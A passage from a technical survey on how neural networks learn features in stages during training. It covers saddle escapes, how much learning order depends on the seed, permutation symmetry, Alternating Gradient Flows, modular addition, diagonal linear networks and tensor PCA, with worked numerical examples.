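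Networks of tanh neurons don't meet the first condition. With small weights, tanh is almost linear, so the weights of all the neurons line up along one direction, as in a linear network. With linear or ReLU neurons, this would make the network behave as if it had a single neuron. But the weights of tanh neurons don't stay proportional to each other as they grow, even if they start that way.

Take a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and another whose weights are both 2. To keep the 2:1 ratio, gradient flow has to change the second neuron's weights twice as fast. At an input of 1, a neuron's incoming weight changes in proportion to its outgoing weight times the slope of its response. For ReLU, the relative rates are 1 and 2, which is the right ratio. For tanh, the slopes are 0.42 and 0.07, so the relative rates are 0.42 and 0.14. The first neuron's incoming weight changes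 three times as fast as the second's, so the weights don't stay in a 2:1 ratio.

Tanh networks have embedded stationary points, since Fukumizu and Amari used tanh in their proofs, but the early growth doesn't lead the run toward them. In simulations with two inputs and a target made from two tanh neurons, Zhang and colleagues found the expected rank-one weights early in training, but they couldn't use their theory to predict what happened after the first drop in the loss. They conclude that tanh networks probably don't have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. Networks with the response $z\tanh(z)$ did learn one neuron at a time, because they behave like quadratic networks near zero and a zero neuron stays at zero.

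This doesn't conflict with Rawal and DeWeese's escape law for tanh networks, which concerns only the first escape from the origin. A network can leave its first saddle as the law predicts without then approaching another saddle.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that in deep networks, a layer's type still predicts whether directions or units separate. In six simulations with more layers, the first layer again had an effective width of one after the first drop and two at the end. They also tested four-layer networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers. Networks that could bypass more layers learned faster, because the bypassed weights could stay near zero. With two layers bypassed, the dynamics resembled those of a two-layer network. Bantzis and colleagues similarly suggest that deep ReLU networks visit saddles of increasing "bottleneck rank", roughly the width of the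 narrowest layer that the function needs. They do not prove this for the later saddles.

These results don't yet amount to a general proof. Nobody has established how close a run must be to an invariant manifold to reach the saddle on it before drifting away. It is also unclear whether the next saddle depends only on the current one or also on the path that led there, as in some of Bakhtin's noisy systems. Zhang and colleagues add that their list of stationary points may be incomplete. If it were complete, a network on a plateau caused by a stationary point would always be computing something a narrower network could compute. Since it may not be, we have to check the weights to know whether this is true of a given plateau.

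### More complex each time, but with different features

In the two-example task, suppose two runs learn the examples in opposite orders:

| | Start | After one unit | After two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A learns | Nothing | The 3 | The 3 and the $-2$ |
| Squared error | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Run B learns | Nothing | The $-2$ | The 3 and the $-2$ |
| Squared error | 13 | 9 | 0 |

Both runs become more complex in the same way, from zero effective units to one and then two. But they learn the features in opposite orders, and neither feature depends on the other. We will therefore conclude that the order repeats if we record only the number of units, but not if we record which example the network fits.

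When each feature has one aligned neuron and the starting sizes are independent normal draws, the growth equations have the same form as in the idealized three-layer linear network. So run B's order again occurs on about 37% of seeds.

In this simple race, extra neurons make the order of the features depend more on the data and vary less between seeds. With ten aligned neurons per feature, the largest starting weights for the two features are usually closer in size, and the weaker feature comes first on only about 15% of seeds. The extra width also shortens the plateaus and makes the stages harder to see.

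If training adds units one at a time and never removes any, the unit count must rise whatever those units learn, so the rise is less informative than it may seem. The substantial claim is that training adds only one or a few units at a time, instead of using the network's full width from the start. To show that features are learned in a fixed order, we also need a reason why the same feature grows fastest at a given stage on every run, such as well-separated singular values in a linear network.

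The loss curves happen to differ here because run A pauses at a loss of 4 and run B at 9. With targets of 3 and $-3$, both runs would pause at 9.

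## The same functions learned in the same order by different neurons

In the two-example task, one neuron ends up fitting the 3 and another the $-2$, but the data don't determine which neuron fits which number. Shuffling a network's hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't change its outputs, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the function it computes.

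Initialization normally draws every neuron's starting weights from the same distribution, so all orderings of a given set of starting neurons are equally likely. Training then applies the same rule to every neuron. If one neuron out of 100 learns a feature, each of the 100 therefore has a 1% chance of being that neuron, even if the network learns the features in the same order and at the same times with every seed.

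### Comparing two runs

Suppose that in run A, neuron 1 fits the target 3, with outgoing weight 3 and incoming weights $(1,0)$, and neuron 2 fits the target $-2$, with outgoing weight $-2$ and incoming weights $(0,1)$. In run B, the two neurons' weights are swapped. Both networks have zero error, but averaging the two networks' weights gives two identical neurons with outgoing weight 0.5 and incoming weights $(0.5, 0.5)$. The neurons are quadratic, so each outputs $0.5\times0.5^2=0.125$ on either example. Together they output 0.25 where the targets are 3 and $-2$, which gives a squared error of $2.75^2+2.25^2\approx12.6$, compared with 13 for a network that outputs only zeros.

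We could match the neurons before comparing them. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) does this for a network and the "teacher" network that generated its training data. The score for each pair of neurons is the product of their outgoing weights times the inner product of their incoming weights. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the matching with the highest total score. For runs A and B, matching neurons with the same number scores 0, and matching neuron 1 in each run with neuron 2 in the other scores $9+4=13$.

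Matching works less well when several neurons share a feature. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a target that depends on a single direction. When the starting weights are small, all the neurons align with that direction or its opposite, and small initial differences determine each neuron's share of the output. In the linear equations for silent alignment, for example, the sum of a neuron's outgoing weight and its useful incoming weight grows exponentially, and the neuron's contribution to the output is proportional to the square of that sum. A neuron whose sum starts twice as large therefore provides four times as much of the output. Two seeds can produce the same function with very different shares, and renumbering the neurons can't make their weights match.

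We can compare the order of learning without matching neurons by recording when each run's outputs acquire each part of the target. A neuron-by-neuron comparison measures something else, so poor agreement there is not evidence that the order changed.

### Averaging over many neurons

Which neuron learns a given function is random, but when many neurons could learn it, the time at which the network learns it varies less between seeds.

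In a two-layer linear network, every hidden neuron contributes to every mode. For a mode with singular value $s$, let $a_i$ and $c_i$ be neuron $i$'s outgoing and incoming weights along the mode's patterns. Near the origin, $(a_i+c_i)/\sqrt{2}$ grows like $e^{st}$. If the starting weights are normal draws of size $\varepsilon$, this combination starts at $\varepsilon Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal draw. With $H$ neurons, the mode's total distance from the saddle starts at

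$$A = \varepsilon\sqrt{Z_1^2+Z_2^2+\dots+Z_H^2},$$

and its escape time is $\ln(1/A)/s$.

The sum of squares has mean $H$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2H}$, so its relative spread is $\sqrt{2/H}$. Taking the square root halves this, and taking the logarithm turns a relative spread into an absolute one. The standard deviation of $\ln A$ is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2H}},$$

or 0.07 for 100 neurons. For a single draw it was 1.11. With $s=1$, these are also the standard deviations of the escape time.

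This matters most for modes of similar strength. Take singular values of 1.1 and 1, with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. If each mode's start depends on a single draw, the weaker mode escapes first on about 16% of seeds. With 100 neurons, that would take a deviation of more than ten standard deviations, so in practice it never happens. (The wider network also starts ten times further from the saddle, which shortens both waits, but this hardly affects the comparison.)

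The same scaling appears in more general theories. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) finds that, in wide networks that learn features, quantities describing training vary between random starts by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$. In deeper networks, this variation can build up strongly from layer to layer. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) adds that narrow networks also differ from very wide ones on average, by an amount proportional to $1/\text{width}$, and that further effects of limited width can accumulate late in training. Averaging over random starts would not remove these differences.

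### Many candidates for each feature

With quadratic neurons, one neuron outgrows the rest instead of all of them contributing together, so the escape time depends on the largest initial value. But the largest of many random draws is also fairly predictable.

Suppose two features have strengths 3 and 2, and each has the same number of candidate neurons already aligned with it. The neurons' starting sizes are independent normal draws, and the table gives them in multiples of the typical size.

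| Candidates per feature | Largest start (middle 80% of seeds) | Chance that the weaker feature comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 to 1.64 | 37% |
| 10 | 1.27 to 2.56 | 15% |
| 100 | 2.28 to 3.28 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 3.05 to 3.88 | 0.2% |

The largest starting value varies by a factor of 13 over the middle 80% of seeds when there is one candidate neuron, but by only 1.4 when there are 100. That is less than the factor of 1.5 between the strengths. We still can't say which of the 100 neurons will learn the function.

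In practice, a neuron usually starts partly aligned with several features. For one class of two-layer networks, *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) predicts which neuron learns which feature with a rule called greedy maximum selection. We make a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Each entry is the feature's strength times the square of the neuron's initial overlap with that feature. We pair the neuron and feature with the largest entry, cross out their row and column, and repeat.

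For example, let features A and B have strengths of 3 and 2. Neuron 1 has squared overlaps of 0.01 with A and 0.04 with B, and neuron 2 has 0.02 and 0.01. Multiplying each squared overlap by the feature's strength gives entries of 0.03 and 0.08 for neuron 1, and 0.06 and 0.02 for neuron 2. Neuron 1 therefore learns B first, even though A is stronger, and neuron 2 then learns A. With many more neurons, each feature would probably have a large overlap with at least one of them, and the difference in strength would matter more.

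### Alternating Gradient Flows

The algorithm of Kunin and colleagues, Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), combines such races into an account of the whole of training. Dormant neurons, whose weights are near zero, race to become active. If $f_i(x;\theta)$ is the output of dormant neuron $i$ with weights $\theta$, and $e(x)$ is the error that the active neurons leave, the neuron's utility is

$$U_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[f_i(x;\theta)\cdot e(x)\right],$$

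evaluated with the weights scaled to length 1. All neurons start dormant, and the first whose accumulated utility reaches its threshold becomes active. The active neurons then settle into their best fit, and any whose weights return to zero in the process become dormant again. The new error starts another race, and this continues until no dormant neurons remain or the loss reaches a local minimum. Each race is a plateau, and each settling is a drop in the loss.

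The threshold depends on how a neuron's output scales with its weights. Let $\kappa$ be the number of weights that multiply together when the weights are small. For a linear or ReLU neuron, $\kappa=2$ (one incoming weight and one outgoing weight), and for a quadratic neuron, $\kappa=3$. The length $r$ of a dormant neuron's weights follows

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \kappa\,r^{\kappa-1}\,U.$$

If the neuron becomes active at $r=1$, integrating this equation gives

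$$\int \kappa\,U\,dt = \begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{1}{r(0)} & \text{if } \kappa=2,\\[2ex] \dfrac{r(0)^{2-\kappa}-1}{\kappa-2} & \text{if } \kappa>2.\end{cases}$$

These are the two escape laws, a logarithmic law at a strict saddle and a power law at a degenerate one. For starting lengths of 0.01 and 0.02, the thresholds are 4.6 and 3.9 if $\kappa=2$, but 99 and 49 if $\kappa=3$, so doubling a quadratic neuron's starting length roughly halves its threshold.

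The starting direction also matters more when $\kappa>2$. With $\kappa=2$, the share of the waiting time that a neuron needs for turning goes to zero as the starting weights shrink, so it has plenty of time to turn toward a direction of high utility. With $\kappa=3$, turning slows down as much as growth does. Kunin and colleagues often assume instant turning anyway, which gives them a lower bound on the waiting time.

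In linear self-attention, AGF shows how the network can learn directions in a fixed order even though the head that learns each one is random. All the dormant heads turn toward the direction, among those not yet learned, in which the inputs vary most. The first head to reach its threshold learns that direction. The maximum utility is proportional to the square of the variance, so variances of 3, 2 and 1 give utilities in the ratio 9:4:1.

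In fully connected linear networks, a mode doesn't belong to particular neurons, so Kunin and colleagues applied the algorithm to perpendicular directions among the hidden neurons instead of individual neurons. The next direction to become active is then the strongest singular direction of the remaining error, as in greedy low-rank learning. They conjecture that this holds in the limit as the starting weights approach zero, and it predicted their simulations well, including some in which the modes didn't line up with the directions of input variance.

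### Learning to add in waves

Kunin and colleagues also used AGF on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 20 numbers, $15+8$ gives 3.

Their network represents each number by a list of 20 values. The list for 0 is a fixed template, and the list for any other number n is the template shifted around by n places. Given the lists for two numbers, the network should output the list for their sum. A Fourier transform splits the template into waves of different frequencies, and each wave's coefficient measures its strength.

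For quadratic neurons, Kunin and colleagues proved that the utility is highest when all of a neuron's weights form waves at the frequency with the largest coefficient. If this coefficient is $|\hat{x}|$ and there are $p$ numbers, the maximum utility is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{27p^3}}\;|\hat{x}|^3.$$

Once a group of neurons has learned this frequency, the error contains only the others, and the one with the next largest coefficient becomes the best target for the remaining neurons. The network therefore learns the frequencies in decreasing order of their coefficients. The derivation assumes that a whole group of neurons activates at once, but AGF activates them one at a time.

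In the experiment, $p$ was 20, the network had 18 hidden neurons, and the template had three waves with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The maximum utilities are then in the ratio 64 to 8 to 1. According to the formula, the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to 0. Gradient descent learned the waves in the predicted order, largest coefficient first, and AGF followed it closely from the same starting weights. By the end, the neurons had split into groups, one for each frequency.

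Each frequency needs a group of up to six neurons, because a quadratic neuron also produces unwanted terms that the group has to cancel. Eighteen neurons are therefore just enough for three frequencies, and each feature here is located in a group rather than in a single neuron. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how neurons end up in their groups. Within a neuron, each frequency grows without affecting the others, and the starting weights determine which one dominates.

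The experiment tests whether AGF predicts a run from its starting weights, and gives less evidence about whether the order would repeat with other seeds. By a rough estimate, ignoring phase differences, the second wave could come first only if its largest starting component were about eight times the first wave's. This should be very rare, since the largest of 18 draws usually varies by no more than a factor of about two. If the coefficients were equal, the starting weights would determine the order.

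Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the result from adding two numbers to combining a sequence of $k$ operations from any finite group. A group is a set of reversible operations that we can chain together, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. In place of frequencies, it has irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the operations. The network learns next whichever remaining representation $\rho$ has the highest score:

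$$\frac{\lVert\hat{x}[\rho]\rVert^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\, n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}.$$

The template's coefficient $\hat{x}[\rho]$ is now a matrix, and $\lVert\hat{x}[\rho]\rVert$ is its largest singular value. $n_\rho$ is the size of the representation's matrices, and $C_\rho$ is 1 if the representation is real and 2 if not.

The order can therefore depend on the length of the sequence. The triangle group has a real representation of size 1 and another of size 2. Suppose their coefficients are 1 and 1.2. For sequences of two operations, the scores are 1 and 1.22, so the network learns the larger representation first. For sequences of five, the scores are 1 and 0.75, so it learns the smaller one first. If all the coefficients are equal, as when each operation has its own input neuron, the network tends to learn smaller representations first. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had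 trouble detecting this tendency because they used sequences of only two operations, for which it is weak.

Experiments with two operations showed the predicted order for several groups. The theory assumes that the scores are distinct and that newly active neurons stay aligned with their representation. It also gives each neuron its own learning rate, which is higher when the neuron's weights are smaller. This makes small neurons grow exponentially, so the waiting time depends only logarithmically on their starting size. With an ordinary learning rate, growth would follow the power law, and starting size would matter more than the theory suggests.

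### When every feature has its own neuron

In a diagonal linear network, each input connects to its own hidden neuron and to no other. The output is

$$\sum_i u_i v_i x_i,$$

so the weight on feature $i$ is $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. The wiring fixes every feature's address, and we can study the order without worrying about which neuron does what.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) worked out the entire sequence of saddles in the limit of vanishing starting weights. We call the negative gradient of the loss with respect to $\beta_i$ the pull on feature $i$. If we measure time in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the starting size of the weights, a feature switches on when its accumulated pull reaches $+1$ or $-1$. The network then settles into the best fit that the features' current signs allow, which changes the pulls.

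Because pull accumulates, the next feature learned need not be the one that would reduce the current error fastest. Suppose features A, B and C start with pulls of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and each switches on when its total reaches 1. A switches on at time 1, when the totals for B and C are 0.9 and 0.5. If learning A changes their pulls to 0.3 and 0.6, B switches on next, at time 1.33. C now has twice B's pull but would need until 1.83. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this contradicts a common belief that training always follows the direction of most negative curvature to the next saddle.

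Features can also switch off. In one of their examples, two inputs have variances of 1 and 0.1 and a covariance of 0.2, and the target weights are $-0.2$ and 2. (The paper lists the second variance as $-0.2$, which is impossible, but 0.1 reproduces its saddles.) With a loss of half the squared error, the stages are:

| Time | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
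| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 6.7 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.012 |
| 23.3 | $-0.2$ | 2 | 0 |

At first, feature 1 gets a positive weight because it partly stands in for feature 2. Once feature 2 is available, that positive weight raises the loss, so it falls to zero. It can't go straight to $-0.2$ because its accumulated pull first has to move from $+1$ to $-1$. By this point, the loss has fallen by more than 90%. If we recorded only the number of active features, we would see 0, 1, 1 and 2, and miss that feature 2 had replaced feature 1.

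The order is simpler if the features are nearly uncorrelated and their target weights are well separated. Pesme and Flammarion proved that the network then learns one feature at a time, from the largest weight to the smallest, and never drops one it has learned. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves, under some assumptions about the training path, that each stage adds at most one feature in a wider class of networks with diagonal weights.

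Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, had already proved that features never switch off if they are negatively correlated with one another and positively correlated with the output. Even then, the network doesn't always learn features in order from most to least useful. In one of his simulations with four features, the last feature learned reduced the loss the most.

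He also worked out which differences in the starting weights can affect the order. If the weight on feature $i$ starts at $C_i\,\varepsilon^{k_i}$, the constants $C_i$ stop affecting the order as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but the exponents $k_i$ still affect it. The seed normally changes only the constants. Changing the order in the limit would require starting some features at a different power of $\varepsilon$. Suppose two uncorrelated features have pulls of 3 and 2. If the stronger one starts at $\varepsilon^2$ and the weaker one at $\varepsilon$, their waiting times are proportional to $2/3$ and $1/2$, so the weaker one is learned first however small $\varepsilon$ is.

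However, the limit may describe later stages poorly. In Pesme and Flammarion's experiments, matching the theory after each successive saddle required much smaller starting weights.

We can sometimes work out the order without training the network. The lasso fits a linear model while penalizing the sum of the absolute weights, and features enter the model as the penalty is relaxed. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, showed that the network's weights, averaged over training up to a given time, solve a lasso problem whose penalty is inversely proportional to that time. The match is exact, in the limit of small starting weights, if each lasso weight divided by the penalty moves in only one direction as the penalty falls. This condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with four features and three training examples. Otherwise the match is approximate,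 though in the cases he plotted the average weights came within 4% of the best lasso score. The example in which feature 1 switches off fails the condition, because that feature's lasso weight is positive at first and negative at the end.

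## Near-equal signals and symmetric data, where the seed decides the order

Real starting weights have a nonzero size, so even at a strict saddle, the seed can decide the learning order when signals are close in strength. If the signals are equally strong, smaller starting weights don't make the order more consistent across seeds.

### How often two features swap

Take two features that leave a strict saddle with growth rates $s_1 = (1+\delta)s_2$, so $\delta$ is the relative gap between them. Each starts at a random amplitude, $\varepsilon|Z_1|$ or $\varepsilon|Z_2|$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal draws. By the earlier ordering condition, the weaker feature comes first if

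$$|Z_1| < \varepsilon^{\delta}\,|Z_2|^{1+\delta}.$$

For a small gap, $|Z_2|^{1+\delta}$ is close to $|Z_2|$, so the condition is roughly $|Z_1|/|Z_2| < \varepsilon^{\delta}$. If we plot the two draws as a point in the plane, it is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The ratio is below $\varepsilon^\delta$ when the point lies within an angle $\arctan(\varepsilon^\delta)$ of the $Z_2$ axis, so

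$$P(\text{weaker first}) \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\varepsilon^{\delta}\right).$$

| Gap in strength | $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ | $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 39% | 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 30% | 16% | 4% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 0.3% |

The probability depends only on $\delta\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so doubling the gap has the same effect as squaring the starting size. At $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the gap must be about 30% to bring swaps down to 1% of seeds. The approximation remains accurate for larger gaps. For growth rates of 3 and 2, it gives one swap in 1,570 seeds, and the full condition gives one in 1,460.

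A handful of runs can easily miss swaps that happen at this rate. With a 20% gap and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the chance that 20 runs all learn the stronger feature first is above 40%. Swaps between close features are also hard to see in the loss. At a 10% gap, the two features' rises usually overlap, so the loss may fall in a single drop whichever feature leads. To detect a swap, we would have to track each feature's strength separately.

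Extra width makes the order depend less on the seed when many neurons contribute to each feature, because their random starts average out. In a two-layer linear network with $H$ hidden neurons, the logarithm of the ratio between two modes' starting sizes has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{H}$. At $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, two modes with a 5% gap swap order on about 3% of seeds with 10 neurons, and practically never with 100. With a 1% gap, they still swap on about 13% of seeds with 100 neurons, compared with 46% for single draws. Extra width therefore narrows the range of gaps that count as "near-equal", but doesn't eliminate it. In a diagonal linear network, each feature has its own neuron, so there is nothing to average and the single-draw formula applies at any width.

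### When the singular values are equal

In the table of living things, the canary–salmon mode and the oak–rose mode both have singular value 1. We could replace them with two mixtures, one separating canary and oak from salmon and rose, and the other separating canary and rose from salmon and oak. These mixtures also have singular value 1 and reproduce the table equally well, as would a pair at any other angle. The data determine only the plane that the two modes span, not a particular pair of directions in it.

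To see what a network does in this plane, let $G$ be the 2×2 matrix of its learned strengths there. With balanced and aligned layers,

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = 2G\,(sI-G),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the matrix version of the logistic equation for one mode. The eigenvectors of $G$ never turn, and each eigenvalue follows its own logistic curve. The seed therefore picks two perpendicular directions in the plane, and the network learns first whichever has the larger starting eigenvalue.

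Suppose a narrow network first learns a direction 30 degrees away from the canary–salmon mode. By then it has 75% of the canary–salmon distinction and 25% of the oak–rose one. Its output for "canary flies" has risen from 0.5 to about 0.88, but its output for "canary has bark" has also risen, from 0 to about 0.22. The second direction corrects this. It would be misleading to describe this run as learning about canaries before oaks, since what it learned first was a mixture that another seed would not choose. (In a wide network, the two eigenvalues start nearly equal, so it learns the whole plane at almost the same time.)

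Features can also be equally strong but still distinct. The sum $x^2+y^2$ keeps the same form if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, but $x^3+y^3$ becomes $(u^3+3uv^2)/\sqrt{2}$ in the rotated coordinates $u$ and $v$. Two equally strong cubic features therefore have definite directions. The network's architecture can also make features distinct, as in a diagonal linear network. In these cases we can tell which feature the network learned first on each run, but the order varies with the seed.

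Two signals that are equally strong in the task can have different strengths in a finite training set. If two Gaussian inputs have exactly equal variances, their measured variances in 1,000 examples will typically differ by about 6%. In a linear network trained to copy both inputs, this gives one of them a slightly larger singular value. With 100 hidden neurons and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the network would learn that input first on practically every seed, as long as all the runs share the same training set. A new sample of 1,000 examples could reverse the order. To find out whether an order comes from the task or from one particular sample, we have to redraw the data as well as the seed.

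### How a symmetry forces a tie

Modular addition has exact ties that no amount of data would break. Suppose a network learns addition modulo 7 and has a separate input neuron for each number (a one-hot encoding). Doubling every number modulo 7 turns each correct sum into another correct sum. For example, $3+5=1$ becomes $6+3=2$. The doubled table therefore contains the same facts as the original, and with one-hot inputs, doubling only changes which input and output neurons stand for which numbers.

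But it does change the frequencies of the waves that networks use for this task. Frequency 1, a wave that completes one cycle over the seven numbers, becomes frequency 2. Frequency 2 becomes frequency 4, which is the same as frequency 3 apart from its phase, and frequency 3 becomes frequency 1. Any run that learns frequency 1 first therefore has an equally likely counterpart that learns frequency 2 first, and another that learns frequency 3 first. So each frequency comes first on a third of seeds. This argument is exact and doesn't rely on the theory of saddles. It assumes only that the random initialization and the optimizer treat all the numbers alike.

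If the modulus is prime, we can map any frequency onto any other by choosing the right multiplier, but with a composite modulus this works only for some pairs. With modulus 20, for example, relabelling the numbers this way can exchange frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9, but frequency 5 always maps to itself. Symmetry alone therefore doesn't rule out a preference between frequencies 1 and 5. In the theory of Kunin and colleagues, however, a frequency's growth depends on its coefficient in the encoding, and a one-hot encoding gives every frequency a coefficient of the same magnitude, so frequencies 1 and 5 also tie.

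In their ordered experiment, the template had unequal coefficients, so relabelling the numbers would have changed the data. The order therefore came from the encoding, not from addition itself. The maximum utility grows with the cube of the coefficient, so even a 10% difference between two coefficients produces a 33% difference in maximum utility.

With one-hot inputs, the seed can determine which frequencies a network uses. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) compares networks trained on modular addition from five seeds. Each network relied on a few key frequencies, which differed between seeds. Removing the key frequencies made a network perform worse than chance, while removing all the others improved its performance. The networks began to generalize at different times, but their loss curves had similar shapes, so someone who looked only at the curves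 could have concluded that all five had learned the same things in the same order.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains in more detail how each neuron settles on a frequency. At the start, a neuron's weights contain every frequency, each with a magnitude and a phase in both layers. If a frequency's input phase is $\phi$ and its output phase is $\psi$, it grows at a rate proportional to $\cos(2\phi-\psi)$. At equal magnitudes, a frequency misaligned by 60 degrees initially grows half as fast as a perfectly aligned one, and a frequency misaligned by more than 90 degrees shrinks at first. The phases gradually align, but a frequency that starts large and well aligned usually dominates by then.

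In that paper's main experiment, 512 neurons learned addition modulo 23, and together they covered all 11 of the task's frequencies. We would expect this if each neuron's frequency were assigned at random, since the chance of missing any would be negligible. With only 18 neurons, random assignment would leave out about two of the 11 on average, and the missing frequencies would vary with the seed. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that, in a generalized version of the task, the neurons' final frequencies are spread uniformly over all the available ones.

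Weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights toward zero, can further reduce the number of frequencies that survive. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), which analyses two-layer networks, weight decay sets the same survival threshold for all frequencies. Random differences in the starting weights and competition between frequencies determine which ones exceed it.

### Several hidden signals in a tensor

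So far the evidence on near-ties comes from simplified growth equations. Gérard Ben Arous, Cédric Gerbelot and Vanessa Piccolo have proved more complete results for tensor PCA, which isn't a neural network but has signals that compete to be learned first in a very similar way.

A tensor of order $q$ is a table of numbers with $q$ indices, so a tensor of order 2 is a matrix. In *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA* (2024), each training example is a noisy tensor of order $q$ that contains several perpendicular hidden directions, $v_1, v_2, \dots$, with strengths $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$. The learner has one estimate for each direction, $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and keeps the estimates perpendicular to one another. The strengths are given, and the loss uses $s_j$ as the strength of estimate $x_j$.

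Let $m_{ij}$ be the overlap between hidden direction $i$ and estimate $j$. In $d$ dimensions, random overlaps start at around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which plays the part of the starting size $\varepsilon$. While they are small and the signal outweighs the noise, they grow approximately as

$$\frac{dm_{ij}}{dt} \propto s_i s_j\, m_{ij}^{\,q-1}.$$

For matrices, the overlaps grow exponentially, so a larger starting overlap shortens the escape time only logarithmically. For tensors of order $q \geq 3$, they follow the power-law growth of a degenerate saddle. If the starting overlap is written as $\gamma_{ij}/\sqrt{d}$, the first overlap to become large is the one with the largest $s_is_j\gamma_{ij}^{q-2}$. This comparison doesn't depend on the dimension $d$, so a larger problem, with smaller starting overlaps, is no more likely to favour the stronger signal.

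As an estimate aligns with a direction, its overlaps with other directions shrink, and so do other estimates' overlaps with that direction. Ben Arous and colleagues call this sequential elimination. Suppose estimate 1 is aligning with direction 1, so that their overlap $m_{11}$ is growing. For a tensor of order 3 in a million dimensions, $m_{12}$ and $m_{21}$ begin to shrink when $m_{11}$ reaches about 0.1. Meanwhile $m_{22}$, which started at about 0.001, loses at most about 0.00001. It keeps almost all of its initial value and grows next.

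The full order follows the greedy rule we used for matching neurons to features, with $s_is_jm_{ij}^{q-2}$ as the entries of the table. Here is an example for order 3, with strengths of 3 and 2 and overlaps measured in multiples of $1/\sqrt{d}$:

| | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 (strength 3) | overlap 0.5, score 4.5 | overlap 0.6, score 3.6 |
| Direction 2 (strength 2) | overlap 1.2, score 7.2 | overlap 0.3, score 1.2 |

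The highest score is 7.2, so estimate 1 recovers the weaker direction first, and estimate 2 then recovers the stronger one. Ben Arous and colleagues call this recovery of a permutation. In exact recovery, estimate 1 recovers direction 1, estimate 2 recovers direction 2, and so on.

A permutation can occur even when the signals are learned in the right order. If the overlap of 0.6 had been 1.5, its score would have been 9, and estimate 2 would have found the stronger direction first, but the pairing would still be swapped. With strengths of 3 and 2 and positive random overlaps, the greedy rule gives a swapped pairing on about 45% of seeds. The weaker direction comes first on only about 32%, which is the relevant figure for stage order.

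### How far apart the strengths must be

For tensors of order 3 or more, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that SGD recovers the directions exactly, and in order of strength, with probability at least $1-1/c$ if all the overlaps start positive and each strength exceeds the next by a factor of at least

$$\left(\frac{24}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;c\sqrt{\ln c}\right)^{q-2}.$$

For order 3, this means a factor of about 16 for a 50% guarantee, 145 for 90%, and 2,055 for 99%. For order 4, the factor for 90% rises to about 21,000. These ratios are sufficient but probably much larger than necessary. Under the greedy rule, with two directions and order 3, a factor of about 9 should give the right pairing on 90% of seeds. That is still much larger than the 30% gap that made swaps rare at a strict saddle.

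They proved that, even without any condition on the strengths, SGD recovers a permutation. *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (2024), by the same three researchers, contains a similar result for gradient flow. If the order of the tensor is odd, however, an overlap that starts negative stays near zero, so gradient flow may find only some of the directions. With two estimates, a given direction starts with no positive overlap on a quarter of seeds. The seed then determines whether and when the learner finds that direction.

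For matrices, much smaller gaps between strengths are enough. If each strength exceeds the next by any fixed percentage, the probability of exact recovery tends to 1 as the dimension grows, given enough samples. In simulations with 500 dimensions and strengths of 3, 2 and 1, SGD recovered the directions exactly for matrices but in a permutation for tensors of order 3. These runs were illustrative and don't measure how often each outcome occurs.

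If the strengths are equal, the matrix problem has the same ambiguity as the two tied modes. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that SGD recovers the subspace spanned by the hidden directions, and derived an equation of the same form as the one for $G$. For tensors of order 3 or more, equally strong directions can still be identified individually. In a simulation with four such directions, the learner found them one at a time, in an order set by the starting overlaps.

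Noise during training can make the order less predictable. *Langevin dynamics for high-dimensional optimization* (2024), the third paper in the series, adds continuous random noise to gradient flow. Near the start, this noise is about as large as the overlaps, so it can reverse a small lead. For tensors of order 3 or more, the proof again requires large ratios between the strengths, while for matrices any fixed percentage gap is still enough.

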